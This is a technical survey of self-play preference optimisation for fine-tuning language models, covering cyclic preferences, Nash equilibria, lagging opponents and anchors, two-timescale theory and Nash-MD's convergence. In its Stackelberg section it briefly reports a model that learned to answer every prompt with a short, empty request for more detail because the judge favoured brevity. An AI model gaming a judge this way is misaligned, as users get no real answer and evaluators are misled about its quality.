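# Slowly updated opponents and reference models in self-play preference optimisation

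## The preference game and why plain self-play can go in circles

Self-play preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models. The model writes answers to a prompt, a judge compares them with an opponent's answers, and training raises the probability of the preferred answers. The opponent can be the current model, an earlier copy of it, or an average over its past versions. The judge is usually a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose.

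These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of adjusting a language model to people's wishes after its first training on text. RLHF usually begins by fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). But comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle because scores always form a ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed dropping the score and optimising against the comparisons directly.

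People have long disputed whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, but a population can hold them even when none of its members does. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally large groups each care about one pair of answers and are indifferent about the rest. The population then prefers the second answer to the first, the first to the third and the third to the second, each time by two to one. A slight change in group sizes makes the best policy under a Bradley–Terry reward switch from always giving the first answer to always giving the second. Munos and colleagues instead propose an equilibrium, which mixes the three answers and shifts only slightly.

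### The game and its equilibrium

A preference model takes a prompt x and two answers y and y′ and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that the judge prefers y. P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one, so the probability is ½ when an answer is compared with itself. A policy π is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x and over answers y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′.

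In the preference game, two players each submit a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their policy's answer. The payoffs sum to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy π* that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic and no single answer beats all the others, because a policy can spread its probability over several answers.

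Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

exploitability of π = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − ½.

It is the margin by which the best possible opponent beats π, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a "duality gap" that is twice this number.

In practice the learner, the model in training, also pays for moving away from a base reference, π_ref. This is the fixed model from which training starts, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the learner's own answers, multiplied by a weight τ. With the penalty on both players, the payoff becomes

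P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref).

One reason for the penalty is that a preference model predicts best on answers like those it learned from. Another is that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues prove, whereas the original game can have many. However, the penalty introduces a bias, because the regularised equilibrium solves a somewhat different game. The larger τ is, the closer this equilibrium lies to the base reference.

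### Plain self-play as a gradient step

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is to let the current model play itself. Each step draws a prompt and two answers, y and y′, both from the current learner. It asks the judge for P(y ≻ y′ | x) and moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) − ½ − τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

If the bracket is positive, the step makes y more likely. Subtracting ½ reduces the noise without changing the expected direction. The gradient passes only through the learner's answer y and treats the opponent's answer y′ as fixed. But the opponent at the next step is the updated model, so the learner and opponent move at the same speed, and each step improves the learner against an opponent that is then replaced.

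Online IPO (identity preference optimisation) samples two answers from the current model. It then fits the difference in their log-probabilities, measured relative to the base reference model, to the judge's verdict. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that the expected gradient of this loss is the self-play update and that its minimiser is the regularised equilibrium.

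From this we know where training can settle, but not whether it will get there. A game with three answers is enough to show the difficulty.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose the judge always prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. The only equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. To avoid sampling noise, this example replaces the gradient step with the multiplicative-weights update, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size is η = 2, which is large, and τ is zero.

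The policy starts with probability 0.40 on rock and 0.30 each on paper and scissors. Paper wins against this policy with probability 0.40 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.55, rock with 0.50 and scissors with 0.45. The first update therefore moves probability from scissors to paper. The table shows the first four updates, then the eighth and the twelfth. Distance is the KL divergence of the current policy from the uniform one, and the average covers all policies up to that row, including the starting policy.

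| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance | Average (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.009 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.331 | 0.271 | 0.012 | 0.399, 0.315, 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.391, 0.335, 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.375, 0.356, 0.268 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.452 | 0.272 | 0.029 | 0.356, 0.375, 0.269 |
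| 8 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.537 | 0.085 | 0.291, 0.366, 0.342 |
| 12 | 0.649 | 0.141 | 0.210 | 0.219 | 0.347, 0.297, 0.356 |

The policy's most likely move changes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and its probability is higher after each change. After twelve updates, an opponent that always plays paper beats the policy 72% of the time, and exploitability has risen from 0.05 at the start to 0.22. The best opponent against the average policy wins only 53% of the time.

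The outward drift does not depend on the starting point. The uniform policy ties with every answer, so the three win rates always average ½. Subtracting ½ from each win rate leaves the update unchanged and makes the win rates average zero, so only the rescaling can change the distance from uniform. That distance grows by exactly log Z, where Z is the factor by which the rescaling divides. Z is the average, under the current policy, of exponentials whose exponents average zero, because the policy ties with itself. Such an average is never below one, so the distance never shrinks, and it grows whenever one answer is doing better than another.

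Cheung proves the general version in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, for games with an equilibrium that gives every option some probability. For any constant step size up to ¼, with payoffs between −1 and 1, play drifts towards the boundary, where at every moment some option has almost no probability. A smaller step only delays this. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears but play still circles. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) show in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that almost every trajectory keeps returning close to where it began. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) find in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from equilibrium even with decreasing step sizes and with other update rules, including gradient descent.

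The KL penalty counteracts the drift. If the base reference is itself uniform, one update of the penalised game multiplies a small deviation from uniform by √((1 − ητ)² + η²/12). At a step size of η = 2, the deviation shrinks only if τ is at least about 0.09. At τ = 0.01, η has to stay below about 0.24. Plain self-play can therefore converge if the penalty is strong or the steps are short. The problem arises when the penalty is weak, which is also when the bias is smallest.

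In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues ran Online IPO on rock, paper, scissors with τ = 0.01. Exploitability did not fall steadily, even with exact gradients. They prove that the last policy of self-play converges for neural policies if τ is large enough, but they leave open whether the method needs that condition or only their proof does. Exploitability also rose at times with their more stable alternatives, so a temporary rise is weak evidence of a cycle.

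### Why the last policy has to be good

Much of the theory gets around the cycling by using the average shown in the table. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that classical results on self-play mainly concern this average iterate, the mixture of all policies met along the way, rather than the last iterate, which is the final policy. Guarantees for the average follow almost directly from each player doing nearly as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight. However, Cheung points out that the standard result chooses the step size to suit a number of updates fixed in advance. With a constant step size, it bounds the average's exploitability only by an amount of the order of the step size.

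For a language model, the larger obstacle is the storage and computation required. To play the average policy, an operator has to keep every past model, pick one at random for each prompt and sample the answer from it. A run of 1,000 updates on a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would leave about 16 terabytes of weights to store and serve. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the storage and inference burden prohibitive, and Chen and colleagues make last-iterate convergence their first requirement for a deployable method. The average also conceals a loss of quality, because each user's answer comes from a single past policy, which may be far from the average.

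Practitioners mostly keep the last model, even when the theorem does not cover it. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which trains in rounds on freshly sampled answers, is one example. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements DNO and notes that the theory returns a uniform mixture of all rounds, while the practical version selects a single checkpoint, which the guarantee does not cover. *COMAL* (2024) states that alignment methods that imitate mirror descent, the family that includes multiplicative weights, converge on average in the unregularised game but diverge in the last iterate.

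### Where slowness can enter

The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that the game's min-max structure calls for "careful conservative updates" if the last iterate is to converge. One way to make self-play updates more conservative is to slow changes to the opponent or the reference model, rather than to the learner.

The opponent can lag behind the learner. The oldest scheme of this kind is fictitious play, in which the learner responds to a uniform mixture of all past policies. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the drawback of the modern version of fictitious play is that the learner spends many games on opponents that are far too weak for it to learn much from. Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, replaces the mixture with a single model whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the learner's.

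The anchor of a KL penalty, the model it keeps the learner close to, can also lag behind the learner. A fixed base reference steadies training but shifts the equilibrium. A slow anchor is a lagging copy or average of the learner, with its own penalty weight λ. It follows the learner and stops pulling on it once the learner stops changing. Nash Prox (Tiapkin and colleagues) uses a slow anchor alongside the fixed one. R-NaD, the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash, uses a copy of the learner that it replaces every K steps.

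A geometric mixture can slow both the opponent and the anchor. In Nash-MD, also from Munos and colleagues, the learner plays against a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the learner's raised to the power 1 − α times the base reference's raised to the power α. The mixture's log-probabilities therefore move only 1 − α times as much as the learner's. In the exact form of the algorithm, the mixture is also the anchor.

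Methods that train in rounds slow the opponent and the reference model by freezing both during each round. DNO and SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization, here a specific algorithm rather than the field) use the policy from the end of the previous round for both. INPO does the same and, as *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes, also keeps a penalty for moving away from the base reference model.

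| Method | Opponent | Anchor of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, Online IPO | Current learner | Base reference |
| Fictitious play | Mixture of all past policies | None |
| Nash-EMA | Moving average of parameters | Base reference |
| Nash-MD | Geometric mixture | Same mixture (exact form); base reference (neural form) |
| Nash Prox | Current learner | Base reference and moving average |
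| R-NaD | Current learner | Periodic copy |
| DNO, SPPO | Copy from the previous round | Same copy |
| INPO | Copy from the previous round | Same copy and base reference |
| COMAL | Learner, within each regularised subgame | Periodic copy, replaced after each subgame |
| GARIP | Average of past policies | Moving average |

The last row comes from work on matrix and board games. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) tested all four combinations of two opponents, current or average, and two anchors, a periodic copy or a moving average. With ordinary settings and ten random seeds per combination, none collapsed, and changing either the opponent or the anchor made less difference than the variation between seeds. Every combination had a slow anchor, so the test does not show whether a slow opponent would have been enough alone. None of the runs involved a language model.

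## What a difference in speed does to the dynamics

Researchers use "two-timescale" for two different arrangements. In game theory and optimisation, it usually means that two players improve their own strategies at different rates. Methods with a slow opponent or a slow anchor have only one learner, and the slow process is a copy of it with no objective of its own. Most of the general theory concerns two separate players, so it applies only partly to self-play.

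### A slow process that seems to stand still

The basic theorem comes from stochastic approximation, the study of procedures that take many small, noisy steps. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, states it for a fast quantity u and a slow quantity v:

u ← u + a · [h(u, v) + noise]

v ← v + b · [g(u, v) + noise]

Both step sizes, a and b, shrink towards zero, and b shrinks fast enough that the ratio b/a does too. As a result, v barely moves while u takes many steps. Suppose that u would converge to a single stable point u*(v) if v were held fixed. Then u settles near that point and follows it as v slowly changes, so the motion of v depends only on g(u*(v), v). If this reduced motion also has a single globally stable resting point, both u and v converge with probability one.

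The theorem requires h, g and u* to change at a bounded rate. It also requires u and v to stay bounded, which usually has to be proved separately. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the fast process tracks the slow one under Markovian noise, where each sample depends on the one before it.

Self-play runs normally update the copy at a fixed rate, whereas the theorem lets the ratio of the copy's rate to the learner's go to zero, so it gives no figure for how slow the copy has to be. A more basic condition to check is that the learner would converge if the copy were held fixed, which depends on whether the copy serves as the opponent or as the anchor.

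Borkar also treats fast processes that never settle. The slow process then responds to a long-run average of the fast motion. If several long-run averages are possible, the theory limits how the slow process can move but does not determine which average will prevail.

### Two players with unequal learning rates

For two separate players, the standard two-timescale method is gradient descent-ascent. One player takes gradient steps to lower a shared payoff function, the other takes gradient steps to raise it, and one of them takes much longer steps. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, analyse the case where the fast player always has one sharply defined best response, while the slow player's problem can have any smooth shape. They set the slow player's step size to 1/(16(c + 1)²) of the fast player's, where c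 is the condition number, a measure of how unevenly curved the fast player's problem is. At c = 10, the slow player's steps are about 1,900 times shorter. Each slow step then shifts the fast player's best response so little that the fast player can stay close to it with a single gradient step.

Lin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than convergence to an equilibrium. They show that the method reaches a point where the slow player can gain almost nothing by changing its strategy locally, but this need not be the last point, and the fast player's strategy may still be changing a great deal there. For games where both players have well-behaved problems, they suggest running the method twice, swapping the players' speeds for the second run, and taking the slow player's strategy from each run.

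When both players have equal learning rates, gradient descent-ascent can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that above some finite ratio of the fast player's learning rate to the slow player's, a regular resting point is stable if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. At such a point, the slow player's choice is locally the best one, taking the fast player's response into account.

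However, unequal rates alone do nothing for a purely cyclic game. In matching pennies, the simplest example, one number describes each player's deviation from equilibrium. Call these numbers p and q, and write p′ and q′ for their rates of change. Near the equilibrium,

p′ = ωq and q′ = −rωp,

where ω sets the speed of the cycle and r is the ratio of the learning rates. The quantity rp² + q² never changes, so the players travel round an ellipse for ever. A larger r stretches the ellipse and shortens the circuit, but it does not bring the players any closer to equilibrium. The result of Fiez and Ratliff offers no help here, because the payoff is linear in each player's strategy and the equilibrium is therefore not strict. The preference game has the same linear form when there is no KL penalty.

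*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a game between a Leader, which writes an answer, and a Follower, which reads the prompt and the Leader's answer and tries to write a better one. In the formal algorithm, the Follower has the higher learning rate. In the language-model version, one network plays both roles under different prompts with a single learning rate, and the ratio of rates becomes a weight on the Follower's part of the loss. Every update for one role also changes the other, so this version does not have two processes running at separate speeds.

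The experiments with this weight mostly measure the split of training effort between the two tasks. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues tried weights of 1, 5 and 10. The Follower beat the starting model on 78.4%, 80.6% and 78.3% of validation comparisons, while the Leader's rate fell from 76.1% to 72.3% and then 71.0%. With a model three times as large, a weight of 1 gave the best scores for both roles, but only because the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty request for more detail, and the judge rewarded brevity and simplicity, among other things.

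The order of play contributes more to this method's stability than the difference in speed does. Since the Follower sees the Leader's answer y, its best reply does not depend on how often the Leader gives that answer. With a KL penalty of weight τ_F, the best reply has probabilities proportional to the Follower's reference probabilities times exp(P(y′ ≻ y | x) / τ_F). The Follower is therefore learning a fixed target. Once it has learned that target, the Leader faces an ordinary reward problem, in which the reward for an answer is its chance of beating the Follower's reply. This removes the cause of the cycling at any ratio of rates.

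However, the solution differs from a Nash equilibrium. In a cycle of three answers, the unpenalised Leader can commit to the one least exposed to a reply, whereas a Nash equilibrium mixes all three. In the comparison at 0.5 billion parameters, the Leader tied with a model trained by Nash-MD, and the Follower beat that model 59% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues prove convergence only for the average iterate and leave the last iterate as an open problem.

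### A linear model of one learner and its copy

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why the copy's role matters when one learner has a slow copy. Near the equilibrium of a cyclic game, the learner's deviation rotates. A complex number x can represent this deviation, with its size |x| giving the distance from equilibrium and its angle showing which answers are too likely. An opponent with deviation y pushes the learner at a right angle to y. Multiplying by i turns a number through a right angle, so x′ = iωy, where ω is the speed of rotation.

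In rock, paper, scissors, a matrix with entries 0, ½ and −½ maps the opponent's probabilities to each answer's win rate minus ½. Its non-zero eigenvalues are ±i√3/2. Near the uniform policy, a small change in an answer's log-probability changes its probability by a third as much, so the speed of rotation is ω = √3/6, or about 0.289.

The copy is an exponential moving average whose deviation z follows z′ = ρ(x − z), where ρ is a rate per unit of time. One update with step size η lasts η units of time, so each update moves the average about a fraction ηρ of the way towards the learner. Every solution of the equations below is a sum of terms proportional to e^(st), so the deviation decays to zero if every s has a negative real part.

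With no lag and no penalty, x′ = iωx, and the learner moves in a circle around the equilibrium. A moving average of the learner that plays no part in training traces a smaller circle, with ρ/√(ρ² + ω²) times the learner's radius. For rock, paper, scissors and ρ = 0.01, that is 3.5% of the learner's radius. The average is therefore much closer to equilibrium than the learner, although neither converges.

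The result changes if the copy becomes the opponent. The learner now follows x′ = iωz, which gives

s(s + ρ) = iωρ, so s = ½ [−ρ ± √(ρ² + 4iωρ)].

The real part of the square root always exceeds ρ, so one solution grows for every ρ and the learner spirals outwards. The lag causes this growth. A current opponent pushes the learner exactly sideways, but a lagging opponent responds to the learner's earlier position, so its push also has an outward part. The growth is fastest, at about 0.30ω, when ρ is close to ω, and it slows but never disappears when the copy is very fast or very slow. Borkar's condition fails here because, without a penalty, a learner facing a frozen opponent keeps moving in one direction and has no resting point.

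A pull of weight τ towards the base reference supplies a resting point. Assume that the base reference sits at the equilibrium, as the uniform policy does in rock, paper, scissors. The learner then follows x′ = iωz − τx, and the exponents satisfy (s + τ)(s + ρ) = iωρ. At the edge of stability, s is purely imaginary, say s = iν. The real part of the equation then gives ν² = τρ, and the imaginary part gives ν(τ + ρ) = ωρ. Eliminating ν shows that the system is stable only if

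τ(τ + ρ)² > ω²ρ.

A lagging opponent can undo the steadying effect of the base reference. Without the lag, any positive τ would make the dynamics stable. With ω = 1 and τ = 0.1, the lag makes them unstable for every ρ between about 0.001 and 9.8. If τ is greater than ω/2, they are stable for every ρ. Nash-EMA has this structure, combining a lagging opponent with a base reference.

The opponent is updated "slowly enough" when its rate is below the lower limit, which is near ρ = τ³/ω² for small τ. Halving the penalty therefore means making the opponent eight times slower. In rock, paper, scissors with τ = 0.01, the opponent's rate would have to be below about 0.000012, a lag of more than 80,000 units of time.

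Using the copy as an anchor has a different effect. The opponent is again the current learner, and a pull of weight λ draws the learner towards its own average:

x′ = iωx − λ(x − z), z′ = ρ(x − z).

The quantity ρ|x|² + λ|z|² measures how far the whole system is from equilibrium. It changes at the rate −2λρ|x − z|², which doesn't include the rotation because the rotation acts at right angles to x. The distance therefore shrinks whenever x and z differ. If they coincide away from equilibrium, the average stands still while the rotation moves the learner away from it, so the distance starts shrinking again. This makes the system stable for all positive λ and ρ.

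Convergence can still be slow. When ρ is small, the deviation decays at a rate of about ρω²/(λ² + ω²). If the anchor were fixed at z, the learner would settle at λz/(λ − iω), which is closer to equilibrium than z is. The anchor then follows the learner inwards. When the pull is strong, the learner stays very close to the anchor, so each update moves the anchor only slightly closer to equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors with ρ = 0.01, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 makes the decay about twelve times slower. The proximal-point method behind Nash Prox relies on the same inward movement.

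The next table gives the growth rate of the part of the deviation that grows fastest or decays slowest in rock, paper, scissors, with both pulls at weight 0.1. At a rate of +0.075 the deviation doubles in about nine units of time, and at −0.100 it halves in about seven.

| Opponent | Target of the pull | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current learner | None | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average | None | +0.075 | +0.033 |
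| Moving average | Base reference | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| Current learner | Base reference | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Current learner | Moving average | −0.100 | −0.009 |
| Moving average | Same moving average | +0.042 | +0.005 |

In this model, therefore, lagging the opponent and lagging the anchor have opposite effects. A lagging opponent gives the learner outdated information about the game, while a lagging anchor leaves that information current and resists the learner's movement. If the same average serves as both, the exponents satisfy s(s + λ + ρ) = iωρ, and one solution always grows, though it can do so very slowly. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the deviation takes about 11,000 units of time to double, so a run of ordinary length might not reveal the growth.

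### Why fictitious play can settle

These results seem to conflict with fictitious play, in which the opponent is a slowly changing average of past policies, yet that average approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The difference is that the learner in classical fictitious play gives an exact best response each time the average changes. This response jumps from one answer to another, so the learner's own policy may never settle.

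Smoothed fictitious play adds a penalty that makes the response change gradually. In the linear model, a learner with a pull of weight τ comes to rest at x = iωz/τ before the average has moved far. The average then follows

z′ = ρ(iω/τ − 1)z,

and spirals inwards at rate ρ for any positive τ. This is the lagged opponent with a base reference, in the limit where ρ is far below τ³/ω². In fictitious play, the average covers the whole history, so its rate falls as 1/t and eventually drops below any such limit. An average with a fixed rate has to start below it.

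Even in the stable range, the learner can be much further from equilibrium than its opponent. Its deviation is ω/τ times the opponent's, or about 29 times for rock, paper, scissors at τ = 0.01. This matters because practitioners usually keep the learner rather than the opponent.

Savcı's experiments with neural networks include the missing comparison, an average opponent with no anchor. Each run trained a policy by self-play and froze it, then trained a new opponent to exploit it. The next table gives that opponent's average return in the Coin Game, a small two-player test game, and its win rate in two board games. Lower numbers mean the policy is harder to exploit. The results are averages over ten random seeds for the Coin Game and eight for the board games.

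| Opponent in training | Anchor | Coin Game | Connect Four | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current learner | None | −1.7 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Average | None | 0.0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Current learner | Fixed policy | +7.8 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Current learner | Periodic copy | −11.1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Average | Moving average | −11.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

An average opponent alone did not reliably improve on plain self-play, while both methods with a moving anchor did far better. This agrees with the linear model on the main point, but the last row fits less well because the model predicts a slow outward spiral when the opponent and the anchor both lag. Either the runs were too short for the spiral to appear or the linear model leaves out something that matters in these games. A moving anchor did not help in two other board games. Plain self-play was already the hardest to exploit in Animal Shogi, and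 no method learned robust play in Hex.

### The same effect in discrete steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, which add an outward drift of their own. GARIP's version for matrix games shows how a slow anchor can counteract that drift. It keeps the opponent current and uses the running average π̄ only as an anchor. With g_t for the payoffs of the available actions against the current opponent, each update computes

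π½ ∝ π_t · exp(η(2g_t − g_{t−1}))

π_{t+1} = (1 − β) π½ + β π̄_t

π̄_{t+1} = π̄_t + (π_{t+1} − π̄_t) / (t + 2).

The first line is a multiplicative-weights step with a correction that estimates the next payoffs from the last two. The second line mixes the result with the average of all past policies, with constant weight β. The third line updates that average.

Savcı proves that the mixing step reduces the learner's distance from the average by exactly the factor 1 − β. Unlike a fixed anchor, the running average introduces no bias. Every equilibrium is a resting point of the method, and every resting point that gives every action positive probability is an equilibrium.

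The local convergence theorem follows from the same factor. Near an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, the game splits into independent rotating modes. Plain multiplicative weights multiplies a mode by 1 + iηω at each step. This number has magnitude √(1 + η²ω²), which is greater than one, so plain self-play drifts outward. The anchor multiplies the mode by a further 1 − β. With a slow average, the mode therefore shrinks once β exceeds about η²ω²/2. For rock, paper, scissors with a step size of 0.1, a β of 0.0005 is enough. With a step size of 2, β must exceed about 0.134.

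The average has its own, slower mode. Expanding Savcı's formula for small steps gives the same decay as the continuous slow anchor, with β = ηλ, so the two calculations support each other. However, the theorem comes from a single-author preprint and covers only starting points near the equilibrium. Savcı conjectures convergence from any interior starting point when β and the steps are small.

β is restricted to small values because larger ones failed in the simulations. With a large β, the learner and its average came to agree before the average had reached equilibrium, and exploitability stayed at around 0.1. The smallest β that caused this stalling fell as the game grew. Games with up to four actions never stalled at any β tested, up to 0.4. The threshold was 0.2 with six actions, 0.1 with eight, 0.05 with ten and 0.02 with twelve. Without an anchor, the same method solved all these games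 almost exactly because its anticipating correction already prevents cycling, so the anchor only did harm there.

Savcı attributes the stall to a large anchor that steers play to the wrong place. Under the linear model, it could also be extremely slow convergence. When the average covers the whole history, its update rate falls as 1/t, and the deviation shrinks only as t raised to the power −ω²/(λ² + ω²). If λ is ten times ω, the deviation falls by about 7% between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, which would look like a standstill in a simulation. Larger games may be more prone to this slow convergence because they tend to have more slowly rotating modes.

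Savcı observed another failure in neural self-play, where a very slow anchor dragged the learner to an exploitable policy. Neither the linear model nor the local theorem predicts this. Savcı shows that in continuous time a delayed anchor can only steady a converging learner, and attributes the collapse to discrete steps. In this explanation, an old policy is so far from equilibrium that a pull towards it makes the learner overshoot. But Savcı's calculation assumes that the old policy came from training without an anchor. In the linear model with an anchor, each new deviation from equilibrium is a weighted average of a shrunken current deviation and an older one, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The collapse must therefore come from something the linear model omits, such as sampling noise, the network's approximation errors or the shape of the game far from equilibrium.

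## Playing against a geometric mixture with the base reference

A geometric mixture avoids the delay that makes a lagging opponent destabilising in the linear model. It combines the current learner with the base reference at every step, so it responds to each update immediately but moves less than the learner does. Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent), which Munos and colleagues introduced along with the preference game, uses this mixture as both the opponent and the anchor.

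### One update of Nash-MD

In its exact form, Nash-MD stores a probability for every possible answer. The step size η and the penalty weight τ together fix the base reference's weight in the mixture, α = ητ. The algorithm first forms the mixture

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − α) · π_ref(y)^α.

It then computes each answer's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m). Finally, it picks the policy π′ that maximises η P(π′ ≻ m) − KL(π′, m), which rewards beating the mixture and penalises distance from it. The solution has a closed form,

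log π_next(y) = (1 − α) log π(y) + α log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ m) + c,

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one.

For example, in rock, paper, scissors with a uniform base reference, η = 2 and τ = 0.05 give α = 0.1. Suppose the learner plays paper 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. The mixture is slightly flatter, with 57.3% paper and 21.3% for each of the others. Scissors wins 68% of the time against this mixture, paper 50% and rock 32%. After the update, the learner plays 55.8% paper, 29.7% scissors and 14.5% rock.

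### Why the last policy converges

Let π* be the regularised equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that every update satisfies

KL(π*, π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + 2η².

The proof adds two inequalities. The first covers the mixing step:

KL(π*, m) ≤ (1 − α) KL(π*, π) + α [KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(m, π_ref)].

The second covers the improvement step:

KL(π*, π_next) ≤ KL(π*, m) + η [½ − P(π* ≻ m)] + 2η².

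Because α = ητ, the bracketed terms add up to η [½ − P_τ(π* ≻ m)], where P_τ is the payoff with the KL penalties included. The equilibrium policy never loses the regularised game, so this quantity is at most zero and can be dropped. The terms combine this way because the same mixture is both the opponent and the starting point of the improvement step.

With a constant step size, the inequality guarantees only that the distance ends up no greater than about 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the steps, using η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t. After T updates, this gives

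KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This schedule also sets the mixture weight, α = ητ = 2/(t + 2). At t = 0, α is 1, so the opponent is the fixed base reference. The base reference's weight falls to 10% by t = 18 and 1% by t = 198, so the opponent approaches the current learner.

The guarantee is weak when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the summarisation experiment described below, the bound is 125,000/(T + 1). The base reference is already within 1/(2τ) = 62.5 of the equilibrium, because otherwise a player at the equilibrium could gain by switching to the base reference. The bound takes about 2,000 updates to fall below 62.5 and 1.25 million to reach 0.1. Early updates can even move the policy further from the equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors with τ = 0.01 and a uniform base reference, the steps are too large for local stability until about the 830th update.

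The theorem also assumes exact win rates and direct control over every probability. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that such analyses rely on the problem being convex in the space of policies. It is generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network.

### The averaging inside the learner

Expanding the closed-form update over all past steps shows how Nash-MD can do without a store of old policies. Under the schedule above,

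log π_T(y) = log π_ref(y) + (1/τ) · Σ w_t P(y ≻ m_t) + c,

with weights w_t = 2(t + 1)/(T(T + 1)) that sum to one. A win rate against a probabilistic mixture of opponents is the average of the win rates against each of them. The sum is therefore the win rate of y against a mixture of all past opponents in which recent ones count for more. The last policy is the exact best response to this mixture under a penalty of weight τ.

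Nash-MD is closely related to smoothed fictitious play. The learner's log-probabilities hold a running average of past win rates, so the algorithm needs only the current policy and the base reference. A neural network trained by gradient steps maintains this average only approximately.

### Comparison with online mirror descent

Online mirror descent, applied to the same regularised game, picks the policy that maximises η P(π′ ≻ π) − KL(π′, m). The penalty is the same as in Nash-MD, but the opponent is the current learner. In the earlier example, it would produce 55.4% paper, 30.8% scissors and 13.8% rock, about one percentage point from the Nash-MD result.

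The standard theory for online mirror descent guarantees convergence only for the average policy. Munos and colleagues cite a later proof that the last policy also converges under this update, but at a speed that depends on the inverse of the base reference's smallest non-zero probability. For a language model, this probability is so close to zero that the guarantee has little practical value. The Nash-MD bound does not contain this term.

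Near the equilibrium, however, Nash-MD and online mirror descent behave almost alike. In rock, paper, scissors with a uniform base reference, online mirror descent is multiplicative weights with a KL penalty, and at η = 2 it is stable only if τ is at least about 0.09. One Nash-MD update multiplies a small deviation by (1 − ητ)√(1 + η²/12), so at the same η Nash-MD is stable only if τ is at least 0.067. At τ = 0.01, the largest stable step size is about the same for both methods. Most of the stabilising effect therefore comes from the KL penalty, which both methods use.

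Munos and colleagues did not expect plain self-play to converge in the last iterate, even in tabular form. Later results have made the contrast less sharp. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, under plain self-play with exact gradients and a large enough τ, exploitability shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by the network's approximation error. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a mirror-descent algorithm for regularised preference games whose last policy also converges. The algorithm's convergence rate adapts to the additive part of the payoff, which is one answer's score minus the other's. This part creates no cycles, because the opponent's choice does not affect which answer is best.

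### In what sense the mixture is slow

The mixture is slow only in that its log-probabilities change 1 − α times as fast as the learner's, because the base reference contributes a constant.

The linear model shows why this matters. Let x be the learner's deviation from an equilibrium at which the base reference also sits, and ω the speed of rotation. For a constant α, the learner follows

x′ = iω(1 − α)x − τx.

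Playing against the mixture still pushes the learner exactly perpendicular to its deviation, but more weakly. The deviation therefore decays at rate τ for any α, and the learner circles fewer times as it converges.

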